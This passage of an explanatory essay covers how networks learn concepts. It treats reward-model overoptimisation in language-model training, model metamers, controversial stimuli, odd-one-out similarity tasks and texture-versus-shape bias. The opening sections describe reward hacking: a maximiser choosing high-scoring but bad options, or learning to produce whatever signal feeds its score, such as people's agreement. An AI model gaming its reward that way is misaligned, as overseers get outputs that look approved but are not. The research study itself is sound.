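Grace and Soares were talking about different properties of a network. One is whether it has learned what a face is, meaning that it sorts or generates ordinary faces much as people would. This depends on how well it does on typical cases. The other is whether its score is safe to maximise, which depends on the highest-scoring option that a search can reach.

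A short calculation shows how the two come apart. Let $v(x)$ be the true value of an option and $s(x)$ the learned score. Suppose that they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every option within reach. If $x_s$ is the option with the highest score and $x_v$ is the best option, then

$$v(x_s)\;\ge\;s(x_s)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;s(x_v)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;v(x_v)-2\varepsilon.$$

Choosing by score therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$. In this case Grace is right that a small $d$ does little harm, however hard the system searches.

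A small average error gives no such guarantee. Suppose there are a million options with true values between 0 and 1, and the score is right for all of them except one, which has a true value of 0 but a score of 2. The average error is two millionths. A system that picks at random will choose that option about once in a million tries, while one that maximises the score will choose it every time. Realistic portraits show that $d$ is small for typical faces, but they don't show how large it can be in the worst case.

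The distinction also answers one of Hibbard's complaints, that it is inconsistent to imagine a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a human. The machine in Yudkowsky's scenario can tell them apart. Its model of the world may represent the difference perfectly while its score, fixed years earlier, rewards both. Many people who worry about advanced AI describe this as a machine that knows what we value but doesn't care about it.

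Yet Yudkowsky also wrote in 2008 that the real problem was communication, because training data can't fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". Networks have since become very good at learning complicated categories from examples, which counts in Grace's favour. If designers could use a system's own understanding of what people mean as its score, better understanding would make the score safer. Hibbard's 2004 proposal was an early attempt at this. But a maximiser might learn to produce whatever signal connects that understanding to the score, such as people's expressions of agreement.

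### Scores for written answers

The premise that a learned value would behave like a learned face is no longer purely hypothetical, because developers already train language models to raise learned scores. A *reward model* is a network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number. It usually learns from pairs of responses in which people marked the one they preferred. If the two responses get scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, the standard formula for the probability that people prefer $a$ is

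$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

A language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The intended concept is something like "an answer that people would approve of on reflection", and the reward model contains the learned version of this concept.

When a search for the image that a network scores highest produces a strange result, the search method may be the cause. Christian and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this problem by using ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to questions about values, such as what the greatest thing ever is. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 of them. Because every token was scored, the best and worst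 answers were the true extremes among one-token answers.

These results are less alarming than a fooling image, since words such as "love" and "freedom" scored high and a person might choose them too. But models trained for similar purposes ranked the words substantially differently, common tokens tended to score too high, and the wording of the question changed the scores in ways that resemble human biases. Some models were also biased against certain identity groups, possibly because training against harmful text led them to penalise the words for those groups. The concept of a good answer that these models learned includes features that nobody intended.

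One-token answers are a very small part of what a language model can write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible 20-token answers, too many to check. For longer answers, researchers instead have to measure what happens as a search pushes the score higher.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate its preferences. When they optimised answers against a small model, that model's score kept rising, while the judge's score rose at first and then fell. If the search consists of generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the judge's score approximately follows

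$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. (This $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original ones, and has nothing to do with Grace's.) The peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, it comes at $d=2.5$, which takes a choice among about 1,400 answers. All the improvement is gone at $d=5$, which would take about 200 billion. Moderate optimisation against an imperfect score can therefore be useful, and the same score can become harmful under more pressure. Larger reward models and more training data moved the judge's score up.

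Newer work supports the objection about retraining, within limits. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly collected new preferences on a language model's latest answers and retrained the reward model on them. Over-optimisation tended to decrease each round as the reward model came closer to the true preferences, but the gains also shrank. Restarting the language model from its original state each round was robust, while other approaches often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The researchers could always get correct preferences for the new answers, but people may be unable to provide them for complicated plans.

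### The version that survives

The reply to Grace doesn't show that networks fail to learn what faces are. A network can model faces very well and still give its highest score to something that isn't a face, and a system that samples doesn't need to find that input. The reply also doesn't show that every system trained on human values will do something monstrous, because high scores and good results can go together, as they did with the one-token answers and the early gains from reward models.

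A conditional version of the argument still holds. If a system searches hard among options far more varied than those its score was trained on, good performance on ordinary cases gives no assurance about the option it will choose. This assumes that the search can reach an option whose score is far too high before anyone notices and corrects the scoring. Limiting the search, penalizing unusual options and retraining repeatedly all make that less likely, but each depends on people recognizing bad high-scoring options in time.

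## Images a network treats as the same

Knowing what a cat is includes knowing which differences don't matter, such as whether the cat has turned round or moved into the shade. Researchers can therefore study a concept a network has learned by finding images that the network treats as the same. If the network responds in the same way to a photograph of a cat and to an image no person would call a cat, the network is discarding information that people use.

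The idea comes from the study of colour vision. Most human eyes have only three types of colour-sensitive cell. Each responds to a broad range of wavelengths with a single overall strength, so the eye reduces light's mixture of many wavelengths to three numbers. Physically different lights can produce the same three numbers and so look identical. Such lights are called *metamers*. A screen can show a yellow lemon using only red, green and blue light because the mixture is a metamer of the light from a real lemon. *MAME* (2025) credits experiments with metamers for the discovery that people do not sense wavelength directly.

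### Metamers for a network

A *model metamer* is a synthetic image that gives nearly the same internal response as a natural one at some stage of a network. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, made such images by adjusting noise. The fullest test is by Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Their procedure was:

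1. Show the network a photograph and record all the activations $A$ at one stage.
2. Start a second picture as faint noise on a grey background, and record its activations $A'$ at the same stage.
3. Calculate the relative difference, $\lVert A-A'\rVert/\lVert A\rVert$.
4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that reduces this difference, without changing the network's weights.
5. Repeat for 24,000 steps.

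The calculation resembles activation maximisation, but the search tries to match a real photograph instead of producing the strongest response.

Many pictures can match at one stage of a network. Suppose, for example, that a stage has a single unit, which adds the values of two pixels. The values 3 and 5 give 8, and so do 7 and 1. Later stages receive only the 8, so their output is the same for both pictures. For the same reason, a picture that matches a photograph at one stage also matches it at every later stage and gets the same label, although the two may differ at earlier stages.

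Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and the network's activations for the two matched far better than those for random pairs of images. They showed people each picture for 0.3 seconds and asked them to choose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They did not require a metamer to look identical to the photograph, because people can notice many differences unrelated to the category.

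People correctly identified ordinary photographs about 89% of the time in a laboratory pilot, and at least as often in the online experiments. Their accuracy on metamers fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last stages of all ten standard networks tested, including five trained on larger datasets. Many metamers from these last stages looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for speech-recognition networks tested with sounds. Training networks on pictures with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, did not make their metamers easier to recognize.

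A metamer matched at a late layer is harder to detect than an ordinary fooling image. Checking the overall size of the logits might expose a fooling image, but the metamer's logits are nearly the same as the photograph's.

In the third sense of matching, the same features drive the network's answers and a person's. Metamers test half of this, whether a person's label stays the same when an image changes in ways that don't affect the network's response. Adversarial examples test the other half, whether the network's label stays the same when an image changes in ways that people ignore.

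A network can resist adversarial attacks well and still have metamers that people struggle to recognise. Adversarially robust training made metamers from late layers easier for people to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. But among 25 networks with robust training, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people recognised the metamers of one much more easily. For every network, metamers from late layers remained harder to recognise than photographs.

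Passing the test proves little by itself, because a network that simply copied its input would also pass. Its only metamer would be the photograph. Failing shows that a network's late stages discard information people need, but the brain may not work by discarding information at all. Feather and colleagues suggest that it might instead represent an object's identity and pose separately, which would let it recognise a cat from any angle without giving any two views the same internal response.

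### Differences between networks

Other networks usually failed to recognise metamers generated from the late stages of a standard ResNet50. Across many networks and stages, the metamers that people found hard to recognise were also hard for other networks. Much of what a network discards therefore seems specific to that network, rather than reflecting a general difference between networks and people.

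Each person might have similar quirks, but the same search can't check for them because it requires access to all the activations and weights. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) uses people's answers instead. Someone sees a scene, then a generated version, and says whether the two are the same. A "same" answer suggests that the person did not take in or remember the differences.

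If the quirks belong to individual networks, matching several networks at once should remove them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, adjusted each picture for several networks in turn. Sets of convolutional networks gave natural-looking metamers even at late stages. Other networks labelled about 42% of the late metamers correctly, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. A set of ordinary vision transformers did not give recognisable late metamers, while a set of robust transformers gave natural-looking ones that other networks often mislabelled. The study had no formal experiment with people. Its "late" stage was 80% of the way through each network, where more of the picture may survive than at the end.

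Matching several networks could also help for a less interesting reason. The more responses a picture has to match, the fewer pictures remain possible, and the original is always one of them. In the two-pixel example, suppose a second network subtracts the second pixel from the first. Only 3 and 5 give both a sum of 8 and a difference of −2, so the search has to recover the original picture, even though neither network has become more like a person.

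Networks can discard different information even when researchers fit them to the same brain recordings. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) used 80 networks from 15 families to predict activity in two visual areas of the brain. They made metamers that preserved one family's predicted responses to a photograph, then tested them on the other families. On their scale, 0 means identical predicted responses and 1 is the average difference between the responses to two unrelated photographs. The average difference between metamer and photograph was 0.09 in the family the metamer was made for and 0.41 in other families. The first figure is low as expected, because the search aimed for that. The second shows that two images can produce nearly the same predicted response in one family but quite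 different responses in another.

### Images that make two models disagree

Researchers can also search directly for images that expose differences between networks. A *controversial stimulus* is an image to which two or more models give clearly different answers. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, started from noise and changed it until, for example, one model saw a 7 and another saw a 3. In its simplest form, the score to maximise is

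$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(7\mid x),\;p_B(3\mid x)\,\}.$$

The score is the smaller of the two probabilities, so it is high only if both models are confident. People then say what they see, and since they can't agree with both models, their answers always count against at least one. The researcher doesn't have to assume a correct label in advance, which is usually necessary when searching for an adversarial example.

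Golan and colleagues give an example of two models that might be indistinguishable on ordinary photographs. Owners usually photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. Let $a$ be +1 if the animal looks like a pet and −1 if it looks wild, and let $k$ be +1 for a phone camera and −1 for a professional one. Suppose that model A's logit for "pet" is $4a$, model B's is $4k$, and both have a logit of 0 for "wild". If $a=k$ in every ordinary photograph, both models assign a probability of 98% to "pet" when $a=+1$ and to "wild" when $a=−1$.

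A picture of a hamster with the traces of a professional camera has $a=1$ and $k=-1$. Model A gives "pet" a probability of 98%, and model B gives "wild" 98%. If a person answers "pet", that answer is about 55 times as likely under model A as under model B (0.982 divided by 0.018). An answer to an ordinary photograph is equally likely under both models, so we can't use it to judge which is more like a person.

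The hamster doesn't show that people use the same features as model A. A third model might recognise pets by their collars and also answer "pet". The method compares the models a researcher happens to have, mostly on whether they give the same answers as people on unusual images. To learn which features matter, the researcher has to know how the models differ, as we do here.

Golan and colleagues tested nine models of handwritten digits and seven models of small colour photographs. When both models in a pair were ordinary classifiers, the controversial image usually meant nothing to people, which counts against both models. Over all the images, a generative model, which also learns what digits look like, best predicted people's answers for digits. For photographs, a hybrid of a classifier and a generative model did best. This gives some support to Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that generative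 models might be harder to fool. However, the generative model predicted people's answers to normal digits less well than ordinary classifiers did, and no model predicted a person's answers as well as the average of other people's answers did.

Noise-like images are an unfair test in one respect, because classifiers learn to tell objects apart, not to reject things that aren't objects. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore searched for images with object-like forms among the outputs of an image generator. They made 1,008 images, each of which two of four robust classifiers put in different categories, and 60 people chose between those two categories for each image they saw.

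Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network. A person's choice always matched exactly one of the two networks, so the four figures had to average about 50%, but no network stood out. According to a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network that matched people well would have scored about 86%, and the others would have scored lower.

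The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Part of this gap may come from how the images were chosen, as with the recognition gap for minimal images. All of the images were difficult for robust networks, but none were chosen because people disagreed about them. Among the 17 networks, the more robust ones did not agree with people more often. Robust training only controls how a network responds to images close to its training photographs, and these images could be far from them.

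Models can differ in which images they treat as similar, as well as in how they label them. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) reports that six models made overlapping predictions about which randomly chosen faces are alike, but clearly different predictions for sets of faces designed to draw out differences between the models.

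### Choosing the odd one out

A label shows which category an image is put in, but not how that category relates to others. Two people can both recognise foxes, cats and starfish and still disagree about which two belong together. In an *odd-one-out* task, an observer sees three images and picks the one that fits least well, leaving the pair the observer treats as most similar.

A network can do the same task without producing any words. It turns each image into a list of numbers, and a researcher calculates the similarity $S$ of each pair of lists. The probability that image $a$ is the odd one out depends on the similarity of the other two:

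$$P(a\text{ is odd})=\frac{e^{S_{bc}}}{e^{S_{ab}}+e^{S_{ac}}+e^{S_{bc}}}.$$

Suppose the similarities are 3 for fox and starfish, 2 for fox and cat, and 1 for starfish and cat. The network then picks the cat with about 67% probability. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a real case like this. Most people picked the starfish, but most vision models picked the cat, because they gave more weight to surface features such as background colour and texture.

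Google DeepMind and its collaborators tried to correct this in work published in *Nature* in November 2025. They could not simply train large models on people's choices. The main collection, THINGS, has millions of choices but only a few thousand images at most, so the models quickly overfitted and lost earlier skills. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, got round this in three steps:

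1. They took a large vision model, left its weights alone, and learned a linear transformation of its output that fitted the human choices. The result was a "teacher".
2. The teacher made odd-one-out choices for a huge number of new triplets of ImageNet photographs. Two images in each triplet came from one broad group and the third from another.
3. They trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

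To test these models, they collected new choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. The table shows how often the models picked the image that most people picked. Guessing would give 33%.

| Triplets | Before | After | One person against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three things of the same kind | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two of one kind and one of another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

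The models improved most at comparing broadly different things, where they had been weakest. On these comparisons, they picked the most popular answer more often than a typical person did. The models also became less certain on the triplets that took people longer. For broad comparisons, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. In one of the original models, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background. After the training, the lizards lay closer to other animals.

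The change also helped with ordinary tasks. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons when the models had to learn each category from a single example. It also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to mislabel. These gains are evidence that the new organisation is useful beyond the similarity task, but they don't show that it is the same as the human one.

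Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, show that a good fit can reveal little about which network produced a set of choices. They fitted linear transformations of 20 networks to the THINGS choices, much as in the first step above. They then used one fitted network to simulate human answers, refitted all 20 to those answers, and checked whether the network that had produced the answers predicted them best. Even with 4.2 million simulated choices, it did so less than 80% of the time, and with 100,000, less than half the time. A flexible fit improves a network's predictions but makes the network harder to distinguish from others. They suggest using images chosen to make the models' predictions differ.

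People's choices also depend on what else they are looking at, but the models trained by Muttenthaler and colleagues do not account for this. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) therefore adds a fourth image to the task as context.

With ordinary photographs, the odd-one-out task tests matching in the first sense, but for similarity instead of labels. It doesn't show which features produce the choice. A network might pick the starfish because the other two are mammals, or because they are furry. A fox, a hairless cat and a fluffy orange towel would help separate these explanations, because a network that relies on fur should pick the cat.

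## Texture bias and shape bias

Few things separate shape from texture as clearly as a hairless cat, which has the shape of a cat without the fur. Researchers can create this separation for any two categories with a *cue-conflict image*, which has the shape of one category and the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. If a network labels that image "elephant", the texture influenced its answer more than the shape did.

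The usual way to make such an image is *style transfer*, which resembles the search for model metamers. A program changes a picture's pixels step by step until a convolutional network's responses to it meet two conditions. The first is that they match the responses to a photograph of a cat, position by position, which keeps the outline and the parts in place. The second is that certain averages match those for a photograph of elephant skin. If $F_i(p)$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $p$, and there are $P$ positions, the averages are

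$$G_{ij}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p).$$

$G_{ij}$ is large when filters $i$ and $j$ tend to respond in the same places, but it does not record where those places are. The search can therefore put the elephant skin's wrinkles anywhere in the picture, including the background.

### What people and networks answered

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 textures from the same 16 categories. They used only pictures and textures that all four networks labelled correctly. This gave 1,280 images, including 1,200 whose shape and texture came from different categories. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

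*Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue. With $n_s$ shape answers and $n_t$ texture answers, it is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

Shape bias was 95.9% for people. Among the convolutional networks, it was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When Geirhos and colleagues told a separate group of people to ignore the shapes and name the textures, that group still showed a substantial shape bias.

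The networks had also done much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but these don't look like photographs, so the unfamiliar style could explain the failures. Cue-conflict images were meant to avoid this problem by staying closer to natural pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category but most shapes were preserved. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both sets and then again on the ordinary one raised accuracy to 76.7%.

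Training on both sets improved robustness, cutting the error score from 76.7 to 69.3 on a benchmark of pictures damaged by noise, blur and bad weather. Training on the repainted pictures alone gave a score of 77.3, although that network did better than the standard one on most of the distortions in the researchers' own tests.

### Recognition from small patches

One reason to suspect texture was that a network can do well on ImageNet without using whole shapes. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 that looks at small patches separately. For each category $c$, it calculates the evidence $e_c$ in each patch $x_m$ and averages over all $M$ patches:

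$$f_c(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}e_c(x_m).$$

The formula ignores where the patches are, so such a network would give an image of five separate wheels a higher score for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

Using patches of 17 by 17 pixels, each less than 1% of a standard picture, BagNet had the right category among its top five answers 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, it did so 87.6% of the time. Some patches revealed shortcuts, such as BagNet often recognising the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up.

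BagNet reaches high accuracy on ImageNet without using the arrangement of distant parts, but ordinary networks might still use it. To test this, Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures while keeping their local statistics. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize. In a separate test that masked parts of a picture, deeper networks combined information from distant parts more than VGG-16 did.

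A small patch can also contain a piece of shape, such as the claw of a hammer. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) rearranged the parts of six black silhouettes that VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, had recognised. The right label stayed among the network's top five answers for five of the six, while people who saw the rearranged silhouettes for a second identified only 23%. The researchers then gave the original silhouettes jagged edges, which change the outline locally but keep the overall shape. People had no difficulty with these, but the network could no longer classify them accurately. Although the sample was small, the results suggest that the network used local pieces of outline, which are neither texture nor overall shape.

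Baker and colleagues also filled 40 silhouettes with the textures of other objects. VGG-19's first answer matched the shape for five of them and the texture for four. The network gave the texture label a higher probability than the shape label for 23 of the 40 images, but for manufactured objects the shape label had the higher probability in 14 of 20. A later paper, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, overstates these results by summarising them as networks classifying by texture.

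### What the ratio hides

On those 40 silhouettes, VGG-19's shape bias would be 5 divided by 9, or 56%, although only 5 of its 40 answers matched the shape, because the formula leaves out the 31 answers that matched neither cue.

Suppose two models each label 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict. The first gives 200 shape answers, 100 texture answers and 980 other answers, so its shape bias is 67%. The second gives 600 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 80 other answers, so its shape bias is 50%. The second model answers by shape three times as often as the first but has a lower shape bias.

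Real networks can also differ in shape bias when they give shape answers about equally often. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports shape and texture answers separately. AlexNet gave shape answers to 19.3% of the images, and Inception-ResNet v2, a much more accurate network, did so for 19.8%. But AlexNet had the higher shape bias, 37.5% compared with 27.9%, because it gave far fewer texture answers.

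A training method can also raise a network's shape bias mainly by making it worse at recognising textures. When Hermann and colleagues applied an edge-detecting filter to half of the training pictures, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 24.8%. Its shape answers rose only from 11.7% to 12.8%, while its texture answers fell from 48.4% to 38.9%. If the texture answers had stayed the same, shape bias would have reached 20.9%.

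### Why networks choose texture

Convolutional networks may be biased toward texture because shape is hard for them to learn. Hermann and colleagues tested this with images of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, training networks to name either the large letter or the small ones. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, so their design doesn't prevent them from learning shape.

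How networks are trained on ImageNet matters more. Standard training uses random crops that can be as small as 8% of a picture. A crop that small may show plenty of a cat's fur but little of its outline, which makes texture the more reliable cue. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Randomly changing the colours and adding blur and noise also raised shape bias, because these changes make surface detail less reliable. The table shows the effect of adding these measures one after another.

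| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| With colour changes, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Also with crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Also with more frequent changes and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

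In this case the network learned to answer by shape more than three times as often. It became better at recognising sketches but 5.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures, where texture is a useful cue.

Architecture had a smaller effect. Networks designed to resemble the human visual system and networks that replace convolution with attention had a texture bias similar to that of ordinary convolutional networks. Hermann and colleagues also found that the later layers contained more information about shape than the networks' answers reflected.

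### Preference, reliance and ability

A network can choose texture over shape when the two conflict and still recognize an object by its shape alone. Suppose a network gives a category 3 points if the texture matches and 2 points if the shape matches, then answers with the highest total. For a cat covered in elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2. The network chooses texture in every such conflict, so its shape bias is zero. For an ordinary cat, "cat" gets 5 points. If we remove the fur texture, "cat" still wins with 2 points because no other category scores.

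This separates three properties of a network:

- *Preference* is which cue determines the answer when two cues conflict.
- *Reliance* is how much accuracy the network loses when a cue is missing.
- *Ability* is whether the network can use a cue when no other is available.

The hypothetical network prefers texture to shape, but it can use either cue alone without losing accuracy. Cue-conflict images measure only that preference, not how well the network can use each cue alone.

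Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, set out to measure reliance instead. They also had three objections to the original images and procedure. The transferred textures contain colours and pieces of outline as well as texture. The textures also cover the background, which gives extra weight to texture in any network that adds up local evidence. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

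Burgert and colleagues took 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories and suppressed one cue at a time. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape too. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and to suppress colour, they converted the picture to grey. Twenty people did the same task, clicking on category names instead of icons. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each observer kept.

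| Observer | 3 by 3 tiles shuffled | 6 by 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

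Shuffling small tiles reduced the basic ResNet-50's performance most, and smoothing reduced it much less. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. With modern training, the same architecture did far better and roughly matched the vision transformer, which again suggests that training matters more than architecture. CLIP's results on these photographs were closest to people's, though it had labelled shuffled face-like regions "human" more often than intact ones.

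However, the comparison between shape and texture is uneven. Burgert and colleagues measured that smoothing left about 52% of a picture's texture, while shuffling 6 by 6 tiles left only about 18% of its shape. The larger drop after shuffling may be partly because shuffling removed more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture. Shuffling also creates false edges between tiles, as they acknowledge.

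The disagreement is partly about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues counted any pattern that repeats across a region as texture, including a wall of bottles, whereas Burgert and colleagues used the word for fine surface detail. In a standard picture, the smaller tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them could cut up the bottles in such a wall. The first group would call this damage to texture, and the second damage to local shape.

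The cue a network relies on also depends on its task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial photographs, smoothing the texture hurt performance much more than it did with ordinary photographs. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour. Someone who asks for a map of farmland may well have the texture of ploughed fields in mind, so relying on texture would not be a shortcut in that case.

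### Whether people can recognise the textures

The human score of 95.9% is hard to interpret if people could not tell what the textures were. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures in two sets of images. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa. If $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance, it is

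$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the original cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. People may therefore have answered "cat" partly because they could not recognise the elephant skin.

Measured shape bias also depends on which answers a network is allowed to give. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all their labels, the first answer matched the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. When they restricted the list, the figures were 20% and 30%. A shape bias calculated from these averages would rise from 16% to 40%, although the networks were the same.

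Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, tests the cues separately. It shows shape alone for ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, and texture alone for ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral. Kappa was 0.98 for these shapes and 0.79 for these textures. If $r_i$ is the position of the right label in a network's ranking for image $i$, its sensitivity to a cue is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

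A right answer in first place counts as 1, one in second place as 0.5, and one in hundredth place as 0.01. The texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the texture and shape scores. It was 49% for a standard ResNet-50, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict images.

Adversarially robust training seemed to increase shape preference on cue-conflict images more than methods designed to teach shape did, but the separate scores on REFINED-BIAS showed that it did not make networks more sensitive to either cue. Some methods that mix or mask training pictures increased sensitivity to both cues, which a ratio can't show.

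But REFINED-BIAS measures a network's ability to use each cue, because shape and texture don't conflict in its images. Its shape and texture scores also come from different categories, each of which Kim and colleagues chose because one cue was especially informative. The 49% therefore depends on how difficult the chosen clocks are compared with the chosen strawberries, and it can't by itself overturn the result for pictures in which the cues conflict.

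### The same pieces in a different arrangement

A silhouette can be recognisable from one piece of its outline, so it doesn't necessarily test whether a network uses the arrangement of parts. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of pictures from identical pieces. For example, the same sixteen square tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

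A diffusion model generated the pairs of pictures. Each time it removed some noise, the model calculated a correction that would make the picture more like a wolf. The program then rearranged the tiles, and the model calculated a second correction that would make the new arrangement more like an elephant. The program moved this second correction back into the first arrangement and combined the two. The finished tiles therefore formed a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

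A network gets a point only if it labels both pictures in a pair correctly. A network that ignored the arrangement would give both pictures the same label and never score. A network that guessed at random among the nine animals would score on about one pair in 81.

| Network | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|
| BagNet, three patch sizes | 1.4–5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 23.6% |
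| DINOv2 (Base) | 61.1% |
| SigLIP (Base) | 77.8% |

The best models came close to the human score. SigLIP, which learns from images and captions as CLIP does, had almost the same ImageNet accuracy as the vision transformer trained on labels (75.0% and 76.4%), so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the difference between them. A high score is good evidence that a network can use the arrangement of parts, but a low score is harder to interpret because the pictures look like paintings and the network may have trouble with the style.

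DINOv2 also did well after learning from images without captions, so language supervision alone doesn't explain the results. Scale may also play a part, since DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, about a hundred times as many as the standard ImageNet training set contains. The comparison can't separate the effect of more data from that of the training method.

Training on repainted pictures and adversarially robust training both raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across all 86 models, the two measures correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

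Doshi and colleagues also tested the models on cue-conflict images with the background texture removed. This raised shape bias substantially and consistently, although the networks and the objects' shapes had not changed. The increase was about as large as the one from training on repainted pictures. This result supports Burgert and colleagues' objection that the original images contain too much texture.

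Researchers have reported very high shape biases for some generative classifiers, which choose the label under which an image generator best accounts for a picture. Such a classifier has to account for the whole picture, so a patch of elephant skin may have less influence on the label. However, a high shape bias would not show that the classifier uses the arrangement of parts, and Doshi and colleagues' 86 models included no generative classifiers.

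### Learning to see as a child does

Newborn babies see blurred pictures with little contrast or colour. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, gave networks similar limitations and removed them gradually. They used measurements of human vision from birth to the age of 25 to set three things at each simulated age:

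- how much to blur the training pictures;
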